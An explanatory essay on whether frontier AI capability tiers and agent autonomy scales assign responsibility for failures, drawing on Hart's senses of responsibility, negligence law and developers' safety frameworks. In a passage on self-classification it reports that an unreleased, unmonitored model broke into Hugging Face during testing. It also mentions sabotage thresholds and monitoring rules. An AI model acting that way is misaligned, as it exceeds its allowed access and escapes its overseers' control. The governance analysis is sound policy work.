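# Do Capability Tiers for Frontier AI Assign Responsibility for Failures?

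## What capability tiers are, and what it means to be responsible

Companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, sort them into tiers according to what each model can do. A model that could help a beginner make a known biological weapon goes into a higher tier than one that could not, and the company promises stronger precautions for the higher tier. It publishes the tiers and promises in a safety framework. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law.

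Researchers have built comparable scales that grade how independently AI agents work. AI agents are systems that carry out a task by taking actions such as browsing the web, running code or editing files.

Tiers and levels read as technical descriptions, but it is easy to draw conclusions about blame from them. If a developer rated its own model dangerous, it seems natural that the developer should answer for the damage. If an agent works with nobody approving its steps, the person who started it seems less to blame when it goes wrong. Whether either conclusion follows depends on what the schemes contain and on what "responsible" means, since the word has several meanings that often apply to different people.

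### Four ways of sorting AI systems

A capability tier is a category for AI models based on what they can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 could give. Developers usually assign the tiers to their own models, a practice known as self-classification.

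A safeguard level grades the protections around a model. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are an example, though the term can be confusing because the company also applied it to models until October 2024. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the ASL-3 protections include filters for dangerous requests, access controls and measures against theft of the model. Strictly speaking, an "ASL-3 model" is a model with ASL-3 protections.

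An autonomy level describes how far an agent acts without a person directing or approving each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the operator level, the user plans the work and the agent helps on request, while at the observer level the user mostly watches.

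A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law puts a model into a regulated class. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The number of operations is a proxy for capability that a developer can calculate before anyone has tested what the model can do.

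One system can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day. That agent has high autonomy and very little power to affect anything. A far more capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. So "advanced" is a poor summary of any of these ratings, and an argument about responsibility that starts from "it was an advanced system" leaves out how the system rates on each scale.

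### Definitions and duties

OpenAI defines "High" functionally, by what a model can do, so whether a model meets the definition doesn't depend on how OpenAI responds. OpenAI also requires security controls and safeguards against misuse before such a model goes to outside users. Unlike the definition, this requirement is a rule about duties, which a company can break.

An example from OpenAI shows the difference. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached "Critical", the tier above High, for cybersecurity. This was a finding about the model. OpenAI also announced that it was pausing the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The pause was conduct, which is what a duty governs.

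Developers print definitions and rules side by side, so "High" can easily come to mean both. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the sentence names a person or company that could fail to do what it demands. Some sentences make a demand without saying who must meet it. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems, lists ways that assigned duties go wrong, drawn from earlier safety research: nobody holds the duty, two parties hold it, or the holder was never told. A rule that "safeguards must be in place before release" leaves room for all of these failures if several companies stand between the model and the public.

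Even a careful description can sound as if it assigns duties. Feng and colleagues call their accounts of each level "descriptive rather than prescriptive", yet they write that the consultant level "shifts more responsibility onto agents". In context, they mean that the agent takes over more of the planning and work, but a reader who has lost money because of such an agent might think the phrase means the agent is accountable for the loss.

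### Hart's four senses of responsibility

The standard way to distinguish these meanings comes from *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), by the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart invented a story about a sea captain, which *Responsibility in the Thought of F.A. Hayek* (Šimo, 2025) reproduces in full. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He blamed the winter storms, but the courts held him responsible for his negligence and for the loss of life and property, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. Hart sorted these uses of "responsible" into four main senses.

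Role-responsibility covers the duties that come with a position, such as the captain's duty to keep the passengers safe. Hart used "position" broadly. If two friends on a climbing trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role-responsibility, even though no law or written contract requires it.

Causal responsibility means only that something brought about an outcome. Storms, objects and failures to act can all have it. Boxer (2014), in *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'*, a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, reports Hart's observation that the tense of the verb matters. Saying that a living person *was* responsible for a loss identifies a cause, while saying that the person *is* responsible holds them liable.

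Liability-responsibility is exposure to a sanction. In law the sanction is punishment or an order to pay compensation, and in morality it is blame. Capacity-responsibility, which the doctors were judging, is the ability to understand what law or morality requires, deliberate about it, and act on the decision.

Hart uses "capacity" to mean the ability to understand an obligation and choose to meet it. This differs from the "capability" that tiers measure, such as whether a model can find and exploit flaws in well-defended software. A model could be in the top tier of every framework and still lack capacity in Hart's sense.

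To see how these senses differ, suppose an accounting firm uses an AI agent to tidy its files. One company, the developer, trained the model. A software company, the deployer, built the agent on top of it and agreed to keep nightly backups. A junior accountant, the user, tells the agent to delete duplicates, and it deletes the only copies of a client's tax records. The backups turn out to have stopped weeks ago. The client misses a filing deadline and must pay a penalty.

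Several parties caused the loss. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) apply Hart's scheme to AI and count anything as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The agent's deletion, the accountant's instruction and the lapse in backups all meet that test. The developer is also a cause if a flaw in training left the model prone to mistake originals for duplicates. Causal responsibility alone therefore rules out few of the parties involved.

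Role-responsibility gives a clearer answer. It was the software company's job to keep backups and the accountant's job to give sensible instructions. The agent also had a task, but Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can have only tasks, not moral or legal duties.

The client may well have a claim against the accounting firm, which she hired and paid. If the accountant was careless in the course of the job, the firm can be liable even though its partners did nothing wrong. The firm may then try to recover the money from the software company under their contract. The client usually cannot rely on that contract herself because, with few exceptions, a contract creates duties only between the parties who signed it.

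On ordinary assumptions, only the accountant and the other people involved have capacity. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do. Philosophers dispute that reason, but the legal position does not depend on it.

If the agent were one level higher on an autonomy scale and nothing else changed, the backups would still be missing, and keeping them would still have been the software company's job. But a court might take a different view of how closely the accountant should have watched the agent. The level can therefore affect a judgment about responsibility without assigning responsibility to anyone.

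These senses of responsibility are connected. According to Porter and colleagues, liability for a harm requires both having caused it and having had a legal duty, so finding the party whose job it was does not settle who is liable. *What's my role?* points out an exception to the causal condition, which is that a party can be liable for another's act without having contributed to the harm at all.

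Accountability, which overlaps with liability, is the duty to explain an outcome and answer for it, whether or not a penalty follows. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argues that Hart tied responsibility too closely to blame and sanction. For Gardner, the basic idea is the ability to give an account of oneself as a rational being, by offering a justification or an excuse. The software company might owe the client an explanation of why the backups stopped even if its contract shields it from paying her anything.

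### The vocabulary of negligence

Much of the legal argument over AI failures in English-speaking countries concerns negligence, the branch of civil law that deals with harmful carelessness. A claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take care not to harm people in the claimant's position. The claimant must also show that the defendant breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty existed to prevent.

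Breach depends on the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable person or company doing the same job in the same circumstances. If reasonable suppliers check each week that their backups are running and this one never checked, it fell short, even if it sincerely believed the backups were fine. Private documents can naturally become evidence here, since someone has to show the court what reasonable suppliers, or reasonable AI developers, do.

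The requirement about the kind of harm is less obvious, and Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause* illustrates it with a boulder that falls on a carelessly driven car and injures a passenger. At a different speed, the car would have been somewhere else, so the carelessness is in some sense a cause. But the risk of being hit by a boulder is not what makes the driving careless, so the law tends not to hold the driver liable. The same reasoning would limit how a claimant could use a tier. A developer's finding that its model could help a novice make a chemical weapon gives little support to a complaint about deleted tax records.

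Strict liability does not depend on carelessness. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution, though the claimant must still prove the defect and the harm. Vicarious liability similarly makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs. *Modern Strict Liability?* recounts a case in which a Coast Guard seaman, returning drunk to a ship in a Brooklyn drydock, turned some wheels on the drydock wall and flooded the tanks. The dock and the ship partly sank. The district court ordered the United States, as the seaman's employer, to compensate the dock's owner. Hart accepted that law can work like this, but Šimo reports that Hart thought morality could not easily do the same, because blaming people regardless of fault violates principles most of us hold.

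### Three ways a tier could assign responsibility

A scheme can assign responsibility most directly by saying so in its text. The evidence would be a sentence that attaches a duty to a tier or level and identifies who bears it. Silence, a disclaimer, or a requirement with no identifiable party behind it counts against it. The kind of responsibility also matters. A framework that requires its developer to install safeguards before release settles part of the question of who must prevent a failure, but it leaves open who answers for one after the safeguards have failed. A claim that the scheme assigns that responsibility too needs support from a separate sentence in the text.

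Readers may also infer an assignment of responsibility that the text never makes. The best evidence would be an experiment in which people read about the same accident with only the tier or level changed, and then say who was to blame. A change in their answers would show that they infer blame from the label. If their answers stay the same, or change only when the story also changes who had control, the label has little effect. News stories, legal filings and company statements that use a tier to argue who was at fault are weaker evidence, because they show that somebody drew the inference but not how common it is. A commentator's hunch that a label "sends a message" should count for very little. Even strong evidence would show only what people believe about responsibility, and they may be mistaken.

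Finally, legal adoption occurs when a statute, regulator, court or contract gives a tier legal effect from outside the company. The evidence for it is a provision or ruling that changes somebody's legal position because of a tier, or because of what a developer promised to do at that tier. It might create a duty, expose the developer to a fine, or let a court treat a broken promise as evidence of breach. It might also create a safe harbour for developers who meet stated conditions. A court's refusal to give the tier any weight would count against adoption, as would a law that sets its own threshold without reference to the company's.

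GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, but a legislature can borrow the idea of a framework without giving legal effect to any particular company's tiers. The companies also keep some distance between their frameworks and the statutes. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, declines to adopt any statutory definition of "catastrophic risk" in it, and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) uses a separate Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, to explain how its practices line up with the Californian and European requirements. A statute can still make a voluntary promise enforceable, whatever the company calls it. The duty then comes from the statute and reaches only the parties and places the statute covers, so a tier that binds a developer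 in California could have no legal effect in a lawsuit against a deployer elsewhere.

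## What the developers' safety frameworks say about who must act

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attach duties to their capability tiers and assign most of them to their own executives, committees and staff.

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's is version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, but the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 on April 17, 2026.

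Anthropic sets four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could commit serious sabotage, and the fourth covers AI that automates research. OpenAI has High and Critical tiers in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Google DeepMind calls its main tiers Critical Capability Levels. In April it added Tracked Capability Levels. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation before a risk becomes critical. At the critical levels, the company must write a safety case, an argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. ConductAtlas reports in a summary of the framework that a corporate governance body must approve the safety case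 before general release.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the model | Internal experts draft the assessment; the CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer approve it | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders | The company, through its own evaluations |
| Who decides on release | The CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer, with extra approvals in some cases | The CEO or someone the CEO designates | A corporate governance body |
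| Who reviews | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust; outside reviewers in defined cases | The board, which can reverse decisions; outside testers when OpenAI sees a need | External parties "where required or appropriate" |
| What must follow at lower tiers | Known weapons: ASL-3 protections. Novel weapons: the same protections over more uses. Sabotage: public reporting on capabilities, monitoring and risk | High: security controls, plus safeguards before release (for self-improvement, security controls only) | Tracked: proportionate assessment and mitigation |
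| What must follow at the top tier | Automated research: ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests | Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Critical: an approved safety case before general release |
| Deployers, users, injured people | Users as possible misusers; deployers only through contract review; no promises to injured people | Users as possible attackers; no duties for deployers; no promises to injured people | Insiders and well-resourced outsiders as security threats |

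### Who has the final say

At OpenAI, staff test a model and write up the results. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has reached High or Critical capability and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It makes a recommendation to the CEO, or someone the CEO designates, who makes the decision. That person also appoints the group's members and can decide without the group.

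In its safety framework, OpenAI lists what each body is responsible for, which is a very clear case of Hart's role-responsibility. The CEO's responsibilities include "accepting any residual risks", meaning those that remain once the safeguards are in place. Most of the people exposed to these risks do not work at OpenAI, and OpenAI does not say how the CEO would answer to them if the decision turned out badly.

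Anthropic builds its process around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report assesses the dangers of the company's models and explains whether the benefits justify them. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can choose some of Anthropic's directors.

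Anthropic might justify going ahead partly by marginal risk, arguing that its model adds little danger to what other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report, not just be informed of it. A check makes sense here because a company under commercial pressure can nearly always point to a competitor. One weakness is that the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so one of the two people whose authority the rule limits would presumably decide whether the argument played a "major role".

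Anthropic also requires outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that an outsider couldn't judge the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it passes the automated-research threshold. It does so if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automation.

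The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, and they are free to criticize the company's reasoning. But they can't block a release, and their comments may arrive after the CEO has approved it. Anthropic hopes the reviews will be finished before the board and the Trust do their own, but does not yet promise this.

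### What happened to "ASL"

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, assigned AI Safety Levels to both models and protections. Version 2.0 stopped assigning them to models in October 2024 because the company wanted to match safeguards to specific capabilities instead of putting a whole model into one broad category. A model might be alarming in biology but unremarkable at everything else, which a single label would not show.

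The idea of successive levels weakened further in March 2025, when Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one. Its stated reason was that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic went further and stopped listing in advance the controls that future levels would need, an approach it had found "overly rigid". The policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about a model's risks and the kinds of attacker that argument should cover. It still uses "ASL-3" as a name for protections that already exist.

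This matters for responsibility because outsiders can check a list much more easily than an argument. They can see, for example, whether two people must approve access to a model's files. But someone has to judge whether a safety argument is "strong", and Anthropic concedes that one party's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Its own CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer settle such questions for now, though it would like third parties with authority over all the leading developers to do so eventually.

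There was a real case for more flexibility. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted to several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Another set was not designed to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better compliance tracking. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

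The lapses do look minor, and a rule that makes people rush their tests is a poor one. Still, the policy contained a number, so anyone could see that the tests were late, even by three days. A company's failure to make a "strong argument" will rarely be as easy to see.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

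What a developer plans to do itself can differ widely from what it recommends for the industry. For models that could help a well-funded team develop novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that these models won't make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, a US research organization.

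Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but says it wants to be ready if it does. The argument is plausible for a long pause or very expensive security, but much weaker for cheap precautions, because a company that takes them loses little ground to competitors.

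Anthropic partly accepts this. An appendix lists what it will do in three situations:

- If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if it has to.
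- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

Anthropic must find the evidence before any of these duties applies, and it warns that it often won't have enough.

Under its clause on competitors, OpenAI keeps its safeguards at full strength unless another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the release and judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

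So missing information about competitors keeps the stronger duty in place at OpenAI, but at Anthropic it means the conditional duties do not take effect. Anthropic's unconditional plans still apply, and it reserves the right to pause for other reasons, but choosing not to use that right would not breach a duty.

### Why the legal definitions sit elsewhere

In a footnote, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense rather than applying the specific thresholds in laws such as California's SB 53. Anthropic's examples are existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems.

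OpenAI's two frameworks set very different thresholds for the harms they cover. The Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. An accident that killed 200 people would far exceed the second threshold but fall well short of the first. A company could therefore keep every promise in a voluntary framework and still neglect a risk that the law required it to manage.

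Anthropic's footnote makes it harder to argue that the statutory numbers apply to the company's voluntary promises, but it can't reduce what the statute requires. It also leaves outsiders with no number for checking whether Anthropic has kept its promises about "catastrophic" risk.

The governance framework also has a section titled "Allocation of responsibility for risk management", which makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the Californian law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice, and its board oversees risk for EU purposes.

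The tiers in that document are numbered, not named, but for cybersecurity and biology the upper two closely follow the wording of High and Critical. The same model can therefore be described the same way on both sides of the Atlantic while a different company is responsible for it on each side. This difference comes from separate sentences about companies and laws, not from the model's abilities. OpenAI could delete its tier tables without changing which company those sentences name.

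### Duties that wait for a classification

Many of these duties start only once the developer decides that a model has reached a tier. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force. But it also reported that crossing the threshold was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Rather than rely on its conclusion, Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

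OpenAI faced a similar problem with Astra. On August 7, 2026, it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities, so it extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. Under the Preparedness Framework, development at Critical must halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI had paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements.

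Whether that was the halt OpenAI had promised depends on whether Astra already counted as Critical in August and whether the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard. OpenAI judged both questions itself. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it announced a revision only two weeks before it designated Astra.

An underestimate is more troubling than a borderline case, because it can mean that nobody takes the precaution. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that classifies its own models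 seems to have a duty to do so carefully, and to take precautions when it isn't sure, so OpenAI's misjudgment would not excuse it from responsibility for monitoring the model.

OpenAI had already taken such precautions in some cases. Its governance framework, published in May 2026, describes treating models as past a threshold when OpenAI couldn't rule that out. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-using tests on models at least as capable as its model Sol. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This duty is much better than "safeguards must be in place" because it specifies who must act and by when.

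OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This requirement would apply to models in every tier, so misclassifying a model would no longer exempt it. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put the requirement into practice.

### Do the frameworks reach anyone outside the company?

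For deployers, users and injured people, Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks are little more than internal rulebooks. Both companies treat users mainly as people who might misuse a model, and they plan to refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and restrict access. The frameworks hardly mention deployers, except that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. OpenAI's framework sets out no duties for a bank that builds a product on a High model. Neither company offers people injured by its models compensation or a way to bring a complaint.

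The companies do promise to explain themselves to outsiders, which is a form of accountability. OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for major deployments. Anthropic promises to publish its Risk Reports, disclose where it has redacted them, and pay for a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, though not of whether its decisions were good.

Anthropic also sets itself public safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and grades its own progress. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its weapons safeguards that performs as well as the outside researchers it pays to find them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, declared the goal complete in October 2026, ahead of the January 2027 target, and removed it from the list. Outsiders can object because Anthropic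 publishes this information, but they have no power to give the company a failing grade.

On a more ambitious reading, a developer that describes what a careful company would do sets a standard for every developer, including itself. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations are the best evidence for this reading. Each begins with what "a frontier developer should" be able to argue, which is hard to read as an instruction to Anthropic's own staff. Critics of Anthropic or of another company could quote the recommendations as an expert view of proper care. Anthropic would reply to its own critics that the standard makes sense only if its competitors also follow it. That reply is reasonable for the most demanding measures, but Anthropic has still said publicly what safety would take.

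OpenAI's framework supports this reading less well. Its appendix describes many possible safeguards but says the list isn't definitive. The Safety Advisory Group decides which safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI chooses the measure of success for each one as it goes. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objects that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". That objection seems right, because it is hard to hold anyone to a standard whose level isn't stated.

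A shared standard would be more convincing if developers agreed on it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, the research group that proposed such policies in 2023, examines what the policies share. It describes little agreement on accountability. METR found that three policies state an intention to explore mechanisms such as oversight by boards or third parties.

The companies also differ on details such as the treatment of insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security must withstand. It reasoned that weapons misuse was more likely to come from a trick that lets many users bypass a model's safeguards than from theft by one of a few employees. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework raised its security standard for misuse risks by adding measures against insider threats. These positions are compatible, since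 a company can guard against ordinary insiders without claiming to stop the most skilled ones. But anyone claiming that "careful developers" protect against insiders would have to specify which insiders, and at which tier.

Anthropic addresses even its four industry-wide recommendations only to companies that train frontier models, not to the businesses that build products on those models or the people who use the products.

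## What autonomy scales for AI agents say, and what the agents' contracts say

Autonomy scales for agents focus mainly on users, whom the developers' safety frameworks barely mention. The scales grade how much a person still decides while the agent works. They therefore seem a better guide to responsibility than a model's capability tier, although most of the people who wrote them were trying to help designers and managers, not courts. The contracts that come with the agents divide responsibility quite differently from the scales.

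### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels with one agent and one request, changing only the division of labor from level to level. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the user asks it to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

An operator plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a page on request. A collaborator shares a plan and a document with the agent and can edit or take over any part of the agent's work. A consultant can ask for changes but may have no way to take control directly, because the agent does most of the planning and asks the user questions. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the activity log and shut the agent off.

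Feng and colleagues put several products from mid-2025 on the scale. In their classification, the user is an operator with Microsoft Copilot, a collaborator with OpenAI's Operator, a consultant with Google's Gemini Deep Research and an approver with the coding agent Devin.

Feng and colleagues regard an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, since a developer could build agents at all five levels with the same model and tools. They therefore criticize developers' safety frameworks, some of which treat a model's success at completing a task alone as a sign of danger. They compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that fails alone but succeeds once a user clicks "approve". Under a pass-or-fail test, the first would count as more dangerous, even though the two differ only by that click.

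If an agent's autonomy is a design choice, either the developer or the customer may have made it. A developer that leaves out an approval step has decided that nobody will check the agent's payments. If approval is a setting, the customer who switched it off made that decision. The autonomy level describes how much control the user has while the agent works, but not who decided to limit that control.

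Feng and colleagues mention accountability only in passing. They recommend operator-level agents for high-stakes expert work, partly because too little human involvement in such work can raise accountability concerns and have legal consequences. They don't say whose accountability they mean.

### Certifying an agent's level

Developers could easily understate how independently their agents act, so Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

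To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The certifier would then run private tests. Giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment could invalidate the certificate, in which case the developer would have to renew it.

Feng and colleagues also sketch a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the required score, it counts as level 5. Otherwise a standby user helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions and then increasingly, until the agent reaches the score. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

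One problem is that the score depends on the agent's ability as well as its design. An unreliable agent sold with no approval step could fail the unassisted round and get a lower autonomy level, even though its customers had no way to correct it. A certifier would also need to inspect the controls in the product as sold.

Even so, certificates would improve on self-classification. They could also be useful evidence after an accident, though they wouldn't make anyone liable by themselves. For example, if a business gave a certified agent access to a database that the certificate didn't cover, an injured person could point to that decision and to whoever made it.

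### Grading by tasks instead of roles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade autonomy by how much of the work a system can do without its "principal", the person or group directing it. Their five grades start above a baseline of no autonomy:

- Restricted: the system can do one automated task.
- Partial: it can do a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take control at any time.
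- Intermediate: it can do most tasks, but relies on the principal for critical decisions.
- High: it can do every task in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees the rest.
- Full: it can do every task without oversight or control.

They adapted these grades from the levels of driving automation and use them to suggest how closely people should watch an agent. A restricted agent may need only periodic review, whereas a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. They list liability among the unresolved questions of governance.

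Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy as only one of four properties, and their examples show why it isn't enough by itself. The Go-playing program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get the intermediate grade for autonomy. But the worst AlphaGo could do was lose a game, while Claude could operate someone's computer. This difference shows up in their grades for "efficacy", which combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. AlphaGo gets a 1 and Claude a 3. Anyone deciding how much care an agent's owner should have taken would surely want to know the agent's efficacy too.

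The scales don't share a vocabulary. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares several of them, including one by Morris and colleagues that names the AI's role instead of the user's. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for a level 2 AI that helps when someone calls on it, while Feng and colleagues use it for the human at level 3, where the AI does most of the work. The OECD's scale has only four levels. If a contract mentioned "a level 3 agent" without naming the scale, the parties could dispute what they had agreed to.

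### How accountability got into the scales

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt the five user roles for regulated settings such as public administration. They write that the levels determine where checkpoints go in a workflow, "who is accountable for decisions", and how people find and correct errors. Feng and colleagues do not claim that the levels determine accountability.

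Safin and Balta don't identify the accountable person at each level, though. Their table describes how the human and the agent interact and gives an example. At the approver level, the agent prepares a complete case file and waits for an official to sign off before it writes to the record. The official may well be accountable for that file, but presumably because of their office and the rules about signing. They would also be accountable if they signed a file that a junior colleague had prepared.

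Safin and Balta also changed the top level. In the original scale, the observer can only watch the agent or shut it off. In their version, the observer "can intervene", and the example is a supervisor who reviews the exceptions that an automated compliance check has flagged. A supervisor who ignores a flagged case has neglected something they could have fixed. That is harder to say of someone who could only shut down the whole system. Both people are "observers" at level 5, so you can't tell from the level's number and name what a person could have done.

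On a more charitable reading of the claim about accountability, an agent's autonomy level reflects an allocation of accountability that already exists. Safin and Balta explain that data protection law, the EU AI Act and internal security policies reserve certain decisions for people, and so limit how autonomous an agent may be. In these settings, the law first determines who must answer for a decision, and the designer then picks a level that fits.

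In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) build this order into their definitions. They use separate scales for what an agent can do (capability, C1 to C5) and what the company lets it do ("allowed autonomy", A1 to A5). Allowed autonomy depends on how much accountability the organization is willing to assume.

| Allowed autonomy | The person's part | What the agent may do | What a failure looks like |
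|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Does the task, calling on the agent | Small tasks on request | An error within one request, which the person corrects |
| A2, "instructions on" | Gives instructions, decides and acts | Offer advice | Bad advice that leads to a worse human decision |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | Multi-step work, if a person approves it, can reverse it or has another way to limit the harm | An unwanted action |
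| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits | Open-ended work without approval of each step | Usually a mistake in the design or the instructions |
| A5, "mind off" | Sets policies | Run operations within those policies | A breakdown in governance or accountability |

The company's reviewers first assess an agent's capability, which sets the highest level they could allow. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they move down until it is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the application.

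Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that went through this process. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4, but the company allows it only A3, because unsupervised repairs could corrupt other data that depends on the drilling data. The other helps engineers interpret reports from oil and gas fields. It is capable of C3 but may only give advice, because badly chosen equipment can't be taken back once it is down a well. They write that this keeps accountability "squarely with the human decision-maker".

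This is a sensible way to run a company, and separating capability from permission improves on scales that merge them. But Zheng and colleagues' "Accountability Implication" column mostly describes kinds of failure rather than who is accountable for them. They are clearest about A5, where they hold the organization that delegated authority accountable.

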